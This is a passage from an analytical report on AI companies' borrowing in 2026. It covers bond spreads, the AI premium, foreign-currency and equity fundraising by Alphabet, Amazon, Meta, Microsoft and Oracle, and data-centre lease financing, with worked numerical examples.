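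The premium changes the decision to invest in a project only when the expected return is very close to the cost of borrowing. With September's premium of about 38 bp, the projects at risk were those expected to return between 6% and 6.38%. A sensible company would probably have turned those down anyway, because shareholders want much more than 6% for taking the risk.

Most hyperscalers also borrow only part of a project's cost. Alphabet's operating cash flow equaled 82% of its capital spending in the third quarter. If a company borrows the other 18% for a $10 billion project, an extra 100 bp of interest costs it $18 million a year.

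### What will the new data centres earn?

Queen's argument depends on the 30% to 50% figure, which is his guess at what the companies believe. TwentyFour Asset Management makes a similar case from past results. It says the hyperscalers have earned an average of 17.75% on their invested capital over 20 years, far more than the 5.5% to 7% they pay to borrow.

Most of that 17.75% came from older businesses, such as search advertising and office software, which need relatively little equipment. An average can also stay high long after new investments have turned bad. If a company earns 17.75% on $500 billion of existing capital and then invests $200 billion at a return of 5%, its average return is:

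($88.75 billion + $10 billion) / $700 billion ≈ 14.1%

The average is still more than twice the cost of borrowing at 6%, even though the new investment loses money after interest.

A project's return depends much more on how long its equipment lasts than on the spread. TwentyFour argues that debt of 30 to 50 years suits data centres because they last a long time. But S&P Global (2026) reports that about 60% of Alphabet's planned spending is on servers, which technology companies usually write off over about six years. In the $10 billion example, $6 billion of servers would lose $1 billion of value a year if they lasted six years and $1.5 billion if they lasted four. The shorter life would lower the project's annual return by 5 percentage points, as much as another 500 bp of interest would.

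Amazon's results allow a rough guess at what recent spending has earned. Sales at its cloud business, AWS, rose 39.3% in the third quarter to $46 billion, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. That is an extra $13 billion a quarter, or $52 billion a year. If AWS keeps a third of the new revenue as operating profit, which is an assumption, it earns about $17 billion more a year than before. Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025 and about $211 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, so the return is somewhere between:

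$17 billion / $211 billion ≈ 8%  
$17 billion / $128 billion ≈ 13%

Both figures could be too low, because some of the money was spent on robots and satellites and some of the newest data centres had barely opened. Even so, they are well below 30%. At returns like these, a 38 bp premium would reduce the profit left after interest by 5% to 19% on a project funded entirely by debt. A finance department would notice that reduction, but it would not be a reason to stop building.

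Meta has seen less return on its AI spending so far. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said its AI businesses should begin to add revenue in 2027, according to *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026).

### Two US bond sales a year

TwentyFour wrote in September that the hyperscalers had absorbed higher funding costs and "changed nothing". That was roughly true of their investment, but they did change how they raised the money.

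The Next Web reported in August that Alphabet planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. The plan made another surprise sale less likely, but it did not specify the size of each sale and applied only to the US.

Three weeks after the August sale, Alphabet completed its first Australian-dollar bond sale, raising A$5.5 billion. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) lists six tranches, with almost two-thirds of the money due within about five years. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds that quarter, so these two deals must have made up nearly all of its bond sales. Still, investors who bought its debt in any currency were offered more within the month.

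Promising to stay out of the US bond market for six months would be a big risk for a borrower that relied on that market alone. Alphabet could keep to such a schedule because it had plenty of cash, bond buyers in other countries and a share price that let it raise large sums from shareholders.

### Bonds in other currencies

Meta and Oracle had sold bonds only in dollars by 26 June 2026, while Alphabet and Amazon had also borrowed heavily in other currencies. Aviva Investors (2026) gives their totals for the year to that date, in billions of each currency:

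| Currency | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| US dollars | 20.0 | 37.0 |
| Euros | 9.0 | 14.5 |
| Canadian dollars | 8.5 | 14.0 |
| Swiss francs | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Sterling | 5.5 | none |
| Yen | 576.5 | none |

The hyperscalers had sold about $63 billion of their roughly $170 billion of bonds in foreign currencies. If they had sold all the bonds in dollars, they would have needed buyers for almost 60% more dollar bonds.

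Most of these sales came before Amazon met weak demand in July, so they were not a reaction to it. The companies needed more money than dollar investors would comfortably supply and seem to have planned for this early.

TwentyFour says Alphabet also went to Britain because it wanted a very long loan more than a large one, and British investors are among the few who regularly buy 100-year company bonds. Alphabet's £1 billion 100-year bond drew £9.5 billion of orders at 120 bp above UK government bonds.

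Foreign borrowing does not always save money. A US company that sells euro bonds usually swaps the euros for dollars and pays a bank dollar interest in exchange for the euros it owes its bondholders. The cost of the swap can cancel out a lower spread. Alphabet earns money in many countries, so it could avoid some of that cost by paying local interest from local income.

Large borrowers also quickly become a big share of smaller bond markets. By early July, Alphabet and Amazon made up about 3% of Canada's investment-grade corporate market and more than 4% of Switzerland's. Five hyperscalers together made up just under 5% of the dollar index, so Swiss funds may already have been as exposed to hyperscaler debt as American ones.

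### Selling shares

Several reports describe Alphabet as having raised almost $85 billion from shares in June 2026, including an investment from Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. Aviva's account is more precise: $84.75 billion was the size of the whole programme, and Alphabet had yet to sell about half of it. The rest was for sale "at the market", meaning that the company sells new shares gradually at whatever price they trade for. (Cleary Gottlieb, which advised Alphabet, puts the offerings at $90 billion.)

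Alphabet sold another $12.4 billion of shares between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). If those sales were part of the same programme, it had raised about $55 billion by the end of September. Alphabet bought back no shares in the quarter.

Avoiding a 38 bp premium would be a poor reason to sell shares. The premium costs $38 million a year on $10 billion of debt, while new shareholders get a permanent claim on the company's profits. But a company never has to repay money it raises from shares, so selling them protects its credit rating and leaves more room to issue bonds later.

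Meta is the clearest case of a company changing course after its borrowing costs rose. Aviva wrote in the summer that Meta and Amazon had relied mainly on debt, and that Meta's longer bonds traded in line with those of many BBB companies, despite its AA- rating. On 26 October, Meta announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock in three parts:

- It offered common shares through a forward sale. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) explains that banks sell the shares now, and Meta receives about $24.9 billion when the agreements settle, by 19 November 2027.
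- It offered $12.5 billion of preferred stock, which turns into common shares in August 2029, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock*.
- It plans to sell up to $60 billion of new non-voting shares at the market, starting in early 2027.

Meta was willing to wait up to a year for the first part of this money, so it did not need all of it at once. It had about $825 billion of future spending commitments and was probably trying to secure funding before other companies used up investor demand. Its chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the common shares, which would mean Meta was raising some of the money from companies it was about to pay.

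Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) lists raising capital as the first purpose of the non-voting shares and paying employees as the second. The shares would also help Mark Zuckerberg keep control of the company. Bond spreads were therefore one influence among several, and perhaps a minor one.

### Who owes a data-centre company's debt?

Technology companies can also leave the borrowing to someone else. Suppose Calder Cloud, the invented data-centre operator, wants a $10 billion data centre without borrowing the money. An investment firm sets up a separate company and puts in $2 billion. That company borrows the other $8 billion, builds the data centre and rents it to Calder for 15 years. The rent covers the interest and repays half the debt.

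The separate company owes the $8 billion, and Calder owes only the rent. If Calder stops paying, the lenders can take over the data centre and claim the rent, but they usually cannot require Calder to repay the loan.

The lenders can still lose money at the end of the lease, when $4 billion of debt remains. If Calder moves out and the building sells for $2.5 billion, they lose $1.5 billion. To reassure them, Calder may have given a residual value guarantee at the start, a promise to cover part of any shortfall. If the guarantee covers up to $1 billion, Calder pays $1 billion and the lenders lose $500 million. The terms vary from deal to deal, so two buildings with the same tenant can carry quite different risks.

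Calder's balance sheet does not show the $8 billion as borrowing, but the lenders depend on Calder for nearly all of their repayment, which is why many funds add such debt to the tenant's. The arrangement rarely saves interest, because lenders charge more for a weaker claim and Calder pays for that through its rent. Calder does gain access to private lenders who might not buy its ordinary bonds, and a partner who shares the loss if the building turns out to be worth little.

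Bonds secured on data centres have become common. Aviva estimated that borrowers sold almost $100 billion of them between Meta's first such deal in October 2025 and early summer. Meta is building Hyperion, its largest data centre, in a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, which committed $7 billion. Meta plans to build its Texas site through a similar partnership with BlackRock.

SpaceX's October deal with Apollo applied the same idea to equipment. An Apollo affiliate would buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX.

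### Did the companies invest less?

Their third-quarter results show no sign of it.

| Company | Previous plan for 2026 | Plan after third-quarter results | Spent in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $75.9 billion |
| Meta | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |

The three companies' spending plans rose 7%, from about $522 billion to $560 billion, based on the middle of each range. Alphabet and Amazon announced their increases in July, within weeks of Amazon's weak bond sale. Alphabet spent 114% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, a faster rise than in either of the two previous quarters. It had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to meet its plan.

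Both companies also expected to spend more in 2027. Wallstreetcn reported that Amazon forecast a significant increase for that year, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the company could afford its plans.

The extra interest was tiny compared with capital spending. A 38 bp premium on all $296 billion of bonds that the five hyperscalers sold in 2026 through 8 November would cost $1.1 billion a year. That is about 1/700 of the $790 billion in capital spending that analysts expected from the technology sector in 2026, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

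These figures do not prove that borrowing costs had no effect. Aviva notes that part of the rise in spending paid for more expensive components, so the number of new data centres grew by less than the budgets. Companies also order chips and sign leases years ahead. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet alone had $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. If higher spreads discouraged new projects in the summer of 2026, the effect might not appear in capital spending until 2028.

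Shareholders may have more influence than bondholders. Amazon's shares fell 7% in late trading after its results, partly because investors worried about how quickly it was using up cash. Meta had already said it would move money from its loss-making virtual-reality business into AI.

### Weaker borrowers had fewer choices

For a company like CoreWeave, whose five-year bond yield rose from 10% to 15% between July and October, the cost of borrowing can determine whether a project goes ahead. A $10 billion data centre with a 13% annual return makes $300 million a year after interest if the company borrows the money at 10%, but loses $200 million a year at 15%.

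Oracle could still borrow at investment-grade rates, but after its July downgrade the amount of its debt was a bigger problem than the interest. It sold $5 billion of preferred stock that converts into shares, and planned to sell another $20 billion of shares at market prices in 2026.

Some investors also avoid a borrower instead of asking for a higher yield. Queen said he passes on a company if he dislikes its plans for issuing debt or the way its managers think about credit markets. Alphabet can easily replace a buyer like that, but a smaller borrower may have to postpone its sale.

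Trouble at weaker companies could still slow the hyperscalers' expansion. Aviva estimated that the hyperscalers had signed about $800 billion of leases that had not yet begun, many for buildings that developers still had to finance. A long lease to Alphabet or Microsoft makes it much easier for a developer to borrow. If lenders refuse anyway, the hyperscaler has to pay for the building itself or wait for the capacity.

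## Was the premium temporary?

The AI premium appeared in late 2025 and was still there a year later. Demand for AI bonds recovered somewhat in August 2026, but the gap in spreads did not close, and in November AI companies had to offer unusually large concessions.

Banks and fund managers measured the gap in different ways, so the rows in this table do not form a single series.

| Date | Measure | Result |
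|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Spreads of nine AI companies compared with the rest of the investment-grade index | Slightly narrower |
| Early December 2025 | Performance of AI-related bonds over 2025 compared with other non-financial bonds | 70 bp behind |
| Early 2026 | Hyperscaler spreads minus the market average | More than 25 bp |
| July 2026 | Hyperscaler yields compared with bonds of similar rating and maturity | About 60 bp higher |
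| 17 July 2026 | Technology spreads minus the market average | 7 bp |
| September 2026 | Goldman's AI average minus ICE's market average | 37 bp |
| Mid-October 2026 | Spreads of the same nine AI companies compared with the rest of the index | 33–42 bp wider (inferred) |
| Early November 2026 | Average concession on new AI bonds minus that on other new bonds | More than 11 bp |
| Early December 2026 | Any of the above | missing |

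Only the two October rows are directly comparable, because they cover the same nine companies and use the same method. Within a year, those companies went from paying slightly less than the rest of the market to paying 33 to 42 bp more.

The two July figures differ so much because MUFG's 7 bp covers the whole technology sector, including many companies that were not building data centres. Bank of America's 60 bp covers only the hyperscalers and compares them with similarly rated borrowers, most of which pay less than the market average.

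### How the gap opened

Goldman's December 2025 figure, which BNN Bloomberg reported, probably measures a difference in returns rather than in spreads. A bond with a duration of 8 loses 0.70% of its price when its spread widens by about 9 bp, so spreads on the AI bonds may have widened by only that much more than spreads on the others. Most of the underperformance was recent. Goldman found that it had grown over the previous month, and AI-linked high-yield bonds had started to fall behind their sector in early November.

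According to The DESK's *Investor Demand*, the fund manager Schroders found early in 2026 that hyperscaler spreads were more than 25 bp above the US investment-grade average, the largest gap in ten years. Hyperscalers had just borrowed heavily. BNY counted $121 billion of hyperscaler bonds issued in 2025, $90 billion of them in the last quarter.

At first, AI issuers drew large orders despite the premium, although investors wanted more yield than they had a few months earlier. Oracle and Alphabet each drew more than $100 billion of orders in February, and Amazon drew about $126 billion in March.

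### The July sell-off

Demand weakened in July. Investors showed limited interest in Amazon's bond sale on 7 July, and SpaceX's new bonds were already losing value. Later that month Alphabet raised its 2026 spending plan to as much as $205 billion and reported negative cash flow, which added to doubts about whether AI investment would pay off. The bonds for Meta's Texas data centre then sold with no reduction from the initial price talk.

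Investors' mood improved within days. In early August, Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K Investment Management, described "positive reactions from investors across corporates and especially technology" in a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives. A rally in Treasuries helped, and Alphabet's bond sale on 6 August attracted heavy orders.

The recovery was only partial, since Alphabet still paid 35 bp more on its 40-year bonds than in February. Bank of America estimated the premium at 60 bp in July, and the September estimate was about 38 bp. These figures suggest that about a third of July's premium had gone by September, though the two estimates are only roughly comparable.

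### Twelve weeks without a hyperscaler sale in dollars

If the premium came only from too many new bonds, it should have shrunk when the five hyperscalers stopped selling them. After Alphabet's August sale, none of the five sold ordinary dollar bonds in the US until Microsoft did on 29 October. The totals confirm this, because Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*, puts their US sales for the year at $182 billion, which equals the $132 billion sold by the end of July plus $25 billion each from Alphabet and Microsoft.

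Goldman's Jeffrey Papai had expected AI spreads to narrow in a quiet fourth quarter. By mid-October they had not narrowed noticeably, and the nine companies' premium was about the same as in the September averages. The spread on Microsoft's bonds due in 2057 widened by about 15 bp over October, to 74 bp, even though the company had sold no bonds in the US for more than nine years.

The cost of insuring AI companies' debt also rose during the pause. *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that credit default swaps on Amazon, Alphabet and Meta hit record highs in October, and that Oracle's reached nearly 300 bp. By the end of the month, Meta's swaps cost 116 bp and Oracle's about 275 bp, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). In mid-July they had cost 76 bp and 189 bp.

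This counts against a simple version of the supply explanation, but the pause covered only one kind of borrowing. SpaceX was arranging its $40 billion equipment lease, and Blackstone and a group of banks had lined up $63 billion for a company that would buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Banks arranging such large deals may well have bought default insurance while they looked for investors. Buyers could also expect more hyperscaler bonds later.

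Doubts about credit were growing too. Wallstreetcn reported that S&P lowered its rating outlooks for Meta and Broadcom in late October, partly because of their off-balance-sheet commitments. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates on 16 September for the first time in three years. *Investors don't want AI bonds* (Mark, 2026) excerpts a MarketWatch story in which Loren Moran of Wellington Management said the market had begun to notice that "capital isn't infinite". Moran also said worries about the weaker parts of the credit market had become much more obvious since mid-September.

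### What Microsoft and Oracle paid

The pause ended when the five hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week. Alphabet and Amazon then turned to smaller or more specialised markets.

| Sale | Size | Longest bond with a known spread | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 29 October | $25 billion | 95 bp (30-year) | More than 4 times the amount on offer |
| Oracle, 2 November | $10 billion | About 335 bp (20-year, inferred) | missing |
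| Alphabet, 2 November | €6 billion | missing | More than €17 billion |
| Two more hyperscaler sales, by about 5 November | $25 billion in total | missing | missing |
| Alphabet in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, 12 November | missing | missing | About $5 billion |
| Alphabet in Canadian dollars, 20 November | C$6 billion | missing | missing |
| Amazon convertible bonds, 1 December | $13 billion | Not comparable | missing |

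Microsoft's banks opened the 40-year tranche at a spread of 135 bp. According to InternetUA, citing Bloomberg, this matched similar bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, even though Microsoft's AAA rating is higher than theirs. Demand was strong enough to narrow the spread. *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reports that orders were more than four times the size of the sale.

The 30-year tranche ended at 95 bp, 21 bp wider than Microsoft's old bonds due a year later. That gap overstates the concession because the old bonds, with a coupon of only 4.5%, trade at about 78 cents on the dollar. Some investors accept a lower spread on a bond priced that far below face value, since they have less money at stake if the company defaults.

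The method used for the earlier sales puts the spread on an ordinary 30-year AA bond at about 78 bp in November (the AA average of 65 bp times 1.2). Microsoft paid 17 bp more than that, about the same premium as Alphabet paid in February, even though Microsoft has a better rating. Atkins notes that Microsoft paid less for ten-year borrowing than it did in 2017 (65 bp compared with 85 bp), although spreads across the whole market were wider then.

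Oracle had a far harder time. Its banks opened the 20-year tranche at about 360 bp, 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) gives coupons of 7.000% to 8.650%. If the highest coupon belongs to the 20-year bonds, and 20-year Treasuries yielded about 5.3%, as Microsoft's 30-year pricing implies for a similar maturity, then:

8.65% − 5.3% ≈ 3.35%, or 335 bp

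An ordinary long BBB bond would have paid a spread of about 134 bp, so Oracle's premium was around 200 bp, or $20 million a year on every $1 billion borrowed. In September 2025, its premium on the same kind of comparison had been about 5 bp. Oracle was still rated investment grade, but its spread was well above the mid-November average of 196 bp for BB bonds, which are rated below investment grade.

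Oracle raised about $10 billion more by selling shares on the same day, at a price 11.2% below the previous close. Together, the two sales raised the full amount it had planned to raise over four years, five days after it announced the plan, Wallstreetcn reported. Bondholders will not face another large sale soon if Oracle keeps to the plan, but they may doubt that it will.

By early November the gap between two hyperscalers' spreads was therefore several times larger than September's gap between AI issuers and the market.

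### Concessions in November

Goldman's Amanda Lynam calculated that AI companies had paid an average concession of about 18 bp on new bonds so far in November, compared with less than 7 bp for other companies. On a $25 billion sale, that difference of at least 11 bp would cost at least $27.5 million a year.

AI deals had averaged a concession of about 8 bp since the start of 2025, so November's was more than double that average. But the November figure covers just a few days, and Oracle's unusual sale could account for much of it.

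Lynam's figures also help separate the effect of a deal's size from the effect of AI. By early November, companies had completed 27 investment-grade sales of more than $10 billion each in 2026, worth $501 billion in total. Fourteen were related to AI and raised about $330 billion. The other 13 were usually much smaller, raising about $171 billion, or $13 billion each on average, compared with about $24 billion for the AI sales.

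### Credit markets when technology shares fell

On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 6.4%, after Democrats won control of Congress. Many of the winning candidates had promised to restrict data-centre construction. Wallstreetcn reported that Goldman's economists thought temporary local bans could affect about 45% of planned US data-centre capacity but did not expect the bans to last.

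Investment-grade bonds barely reacted in comparison. Their average spread was about 89 bp the evening before the sell-off, only 4 bp below its March high, and 90 bp on 16 November. It may have risen higher between those dates, but any jump did not last.

Most of the autumn's widening had therefore happened before the worst day for shares. EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026) reports that investment-grade spreads rose 11 bp while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10%. That widening would have lowered the bond index by around 0.7%, given its duration of about 6.4.

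Lenders had some reason to be calmer than shareholders. A company barred from building a data centre may lose future profits, but it doesn't need to borrow for the project and can still repay its existing bonds from its other businesses. A ban would be much worse for lenders to a half-built project with no other income. Lynam expected investors in riskier data-centre deals to look closely at how the deals were structured and at the quality of the tenant.

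Alphabet could still raise money easily. A week after the sell-off, its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars drew about $5 billion of early orders, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). Some of those orders came from the banks arranging the sale, so outside demand was lower. Eight days later, Alphabet raised about US$4.2 billion in Canada, according to Reuters' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). Alphabet had told US investors in August that it would not sell to them again that year, and its November sales were in other markets.

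### Did traditional issuers keep their low spreads?

Traditional issuers kept their small concessions, but their spreads rose. The market average went from 78 bp in September to 90 bp on 16 November. AI bonds are too small a part of the market to explain that on their own. If technology is a fair stand-in for AI issuers, at 10.7% of the index, their average spread would have had to widen by:

12 bp / 0.107 ≈ 112 bp

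That would put the average AI spread near 227 bp, which is hard to believe when Microsoft could borrow for 30 years at a spread of 95 bp. If AI spreads widened by a more plausible 30 to 50 bp, then everyone else's widened by about 7 to 10 bp.

An extra 10 bp costs a company $1 million a year on $1 billion of debt, so this was a modest change. The weakest companies fared much worse. Spreads on CCC bonds, near the bottom of the high-yield market, passed 1,200 bp in late November.

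Traditional issuers could also still raise very large sums. Atkins reports that the media company Skydance sold $30 billion of investment-grade bonds, more than any AI company had raised in one dollar sale since Amazon in March. If the money was for a takeover, as seems likely, the sale came after Aon's, since Aon's was still the year's second-largest acquisition financing in mid-September. It would then be the closest thing to a traditional deal on the AI companies' scale, but its spread and concession are missing, so it can't be used to tell whether size or AI mattered more.

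Buyers were clearly still willing to buy corporate debt in general, since investment-grade sales set an annual record. Ehsan reports that, by Bloomberg's count, sales reached $1.76 trillion on 26 October, passing the 2020 total of roughly $1.75 trillion. The trade-group figure of $1.9 trillion through August is larger, probably because it includes riskier bonds.

By early November, investment-grade bonds had returned only 0.1% more than Treasuries in 2026. A spread of about 80 bp pays roughly 0.67% over ten months, so price losses from wider spreads had offset most of that income.

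### Did spreads stay wide while supply kept coming?

Hyperscalers' bond sales for the year reached $296 billion, well above Goldman's forecast, and AI concessions rose, at least until mid-November. But this was a weak test of the supply explanation, because interest rates, politics and rating outlooks all changed in the same weeks. Spreads also stayed wide in September and October, when the hyperscalers sold few bonds.

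December is a better test because companies usually sell few bonds then. Goldman expected spreads to end the year slightly below their early-November level, mainly for that reason. Companies may also have brought some of their 2027 borrowing forward to November, which would leave them with less to sell early in the new year.

Amazon interrupted the quiet period on 1 December by selling $13 billion of convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares if the share price rises enough. Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale* gives an interest rate of 0.75%. An ordinary bond might have cost Amazon about 5%, or $650 million a year instead of $98 million. The saving would be roughly $1.7 billion over the three years or so until the bonds mature, but Amazon planned to spend $1.39 billion on contracts to limit the number of new shares, so the main attraction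 may have been a different group of buyers.

### Did higher yields bring buyers back?

Lon Erickson of Thornburg told Reuters in September that many investors were holding back cash to buy hyperscaler bonds if spreads widened. Buyers did return for individual sales. Microsoft's offering was heavily oversubscribed, and even Oracle sold all its bonds once it offered up to 8.65%.

But a bond will nearly always sell if its yield is high enough. A stronger version of the forecast is that returning buyers would push spreads down again, and there was little sign of this. Microsoft's new bonds traded 2 to 3 bp wider the day after the sale, following disappointing news from Amazon and Intel. John Briggs of Natixis pointed out in Ehsan's article that investors whose AI bonds are losing value are less interested in buying more. Higher yields can therefore drive some buyers away, at least while prices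 are falling.

High Treasury yields also made it easier for investors to buy bonds without a wide spread. Microsoft's 30-year bonds paid 6.25%, of which only 0.95 percentage points came from the spread. An insurer that needed a 6% return could buy them and hardly care whether the AI premium was 15 or 30 bp.

At the end of November, Matt Brill of Invesco was still keeping cash in reserve because AI bonds were likely to get cheaper, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* in *Fortune* (Brill, 2026). Brill also put the market's average spread in the high 70s, well below the 90 bp of mid-November. That figure is probably out of date, because the article says Microsoft had sold no debt in 2026 and leaves out Oracle's November bonds.

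Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, so their need to borrow could start to fall in 2028. Their debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation had grown by $323 billion. This measure of earnings leaves out the cost of building data centres, which the companies are borrowing to pay for, so the ratio is less reassuring than it looks.
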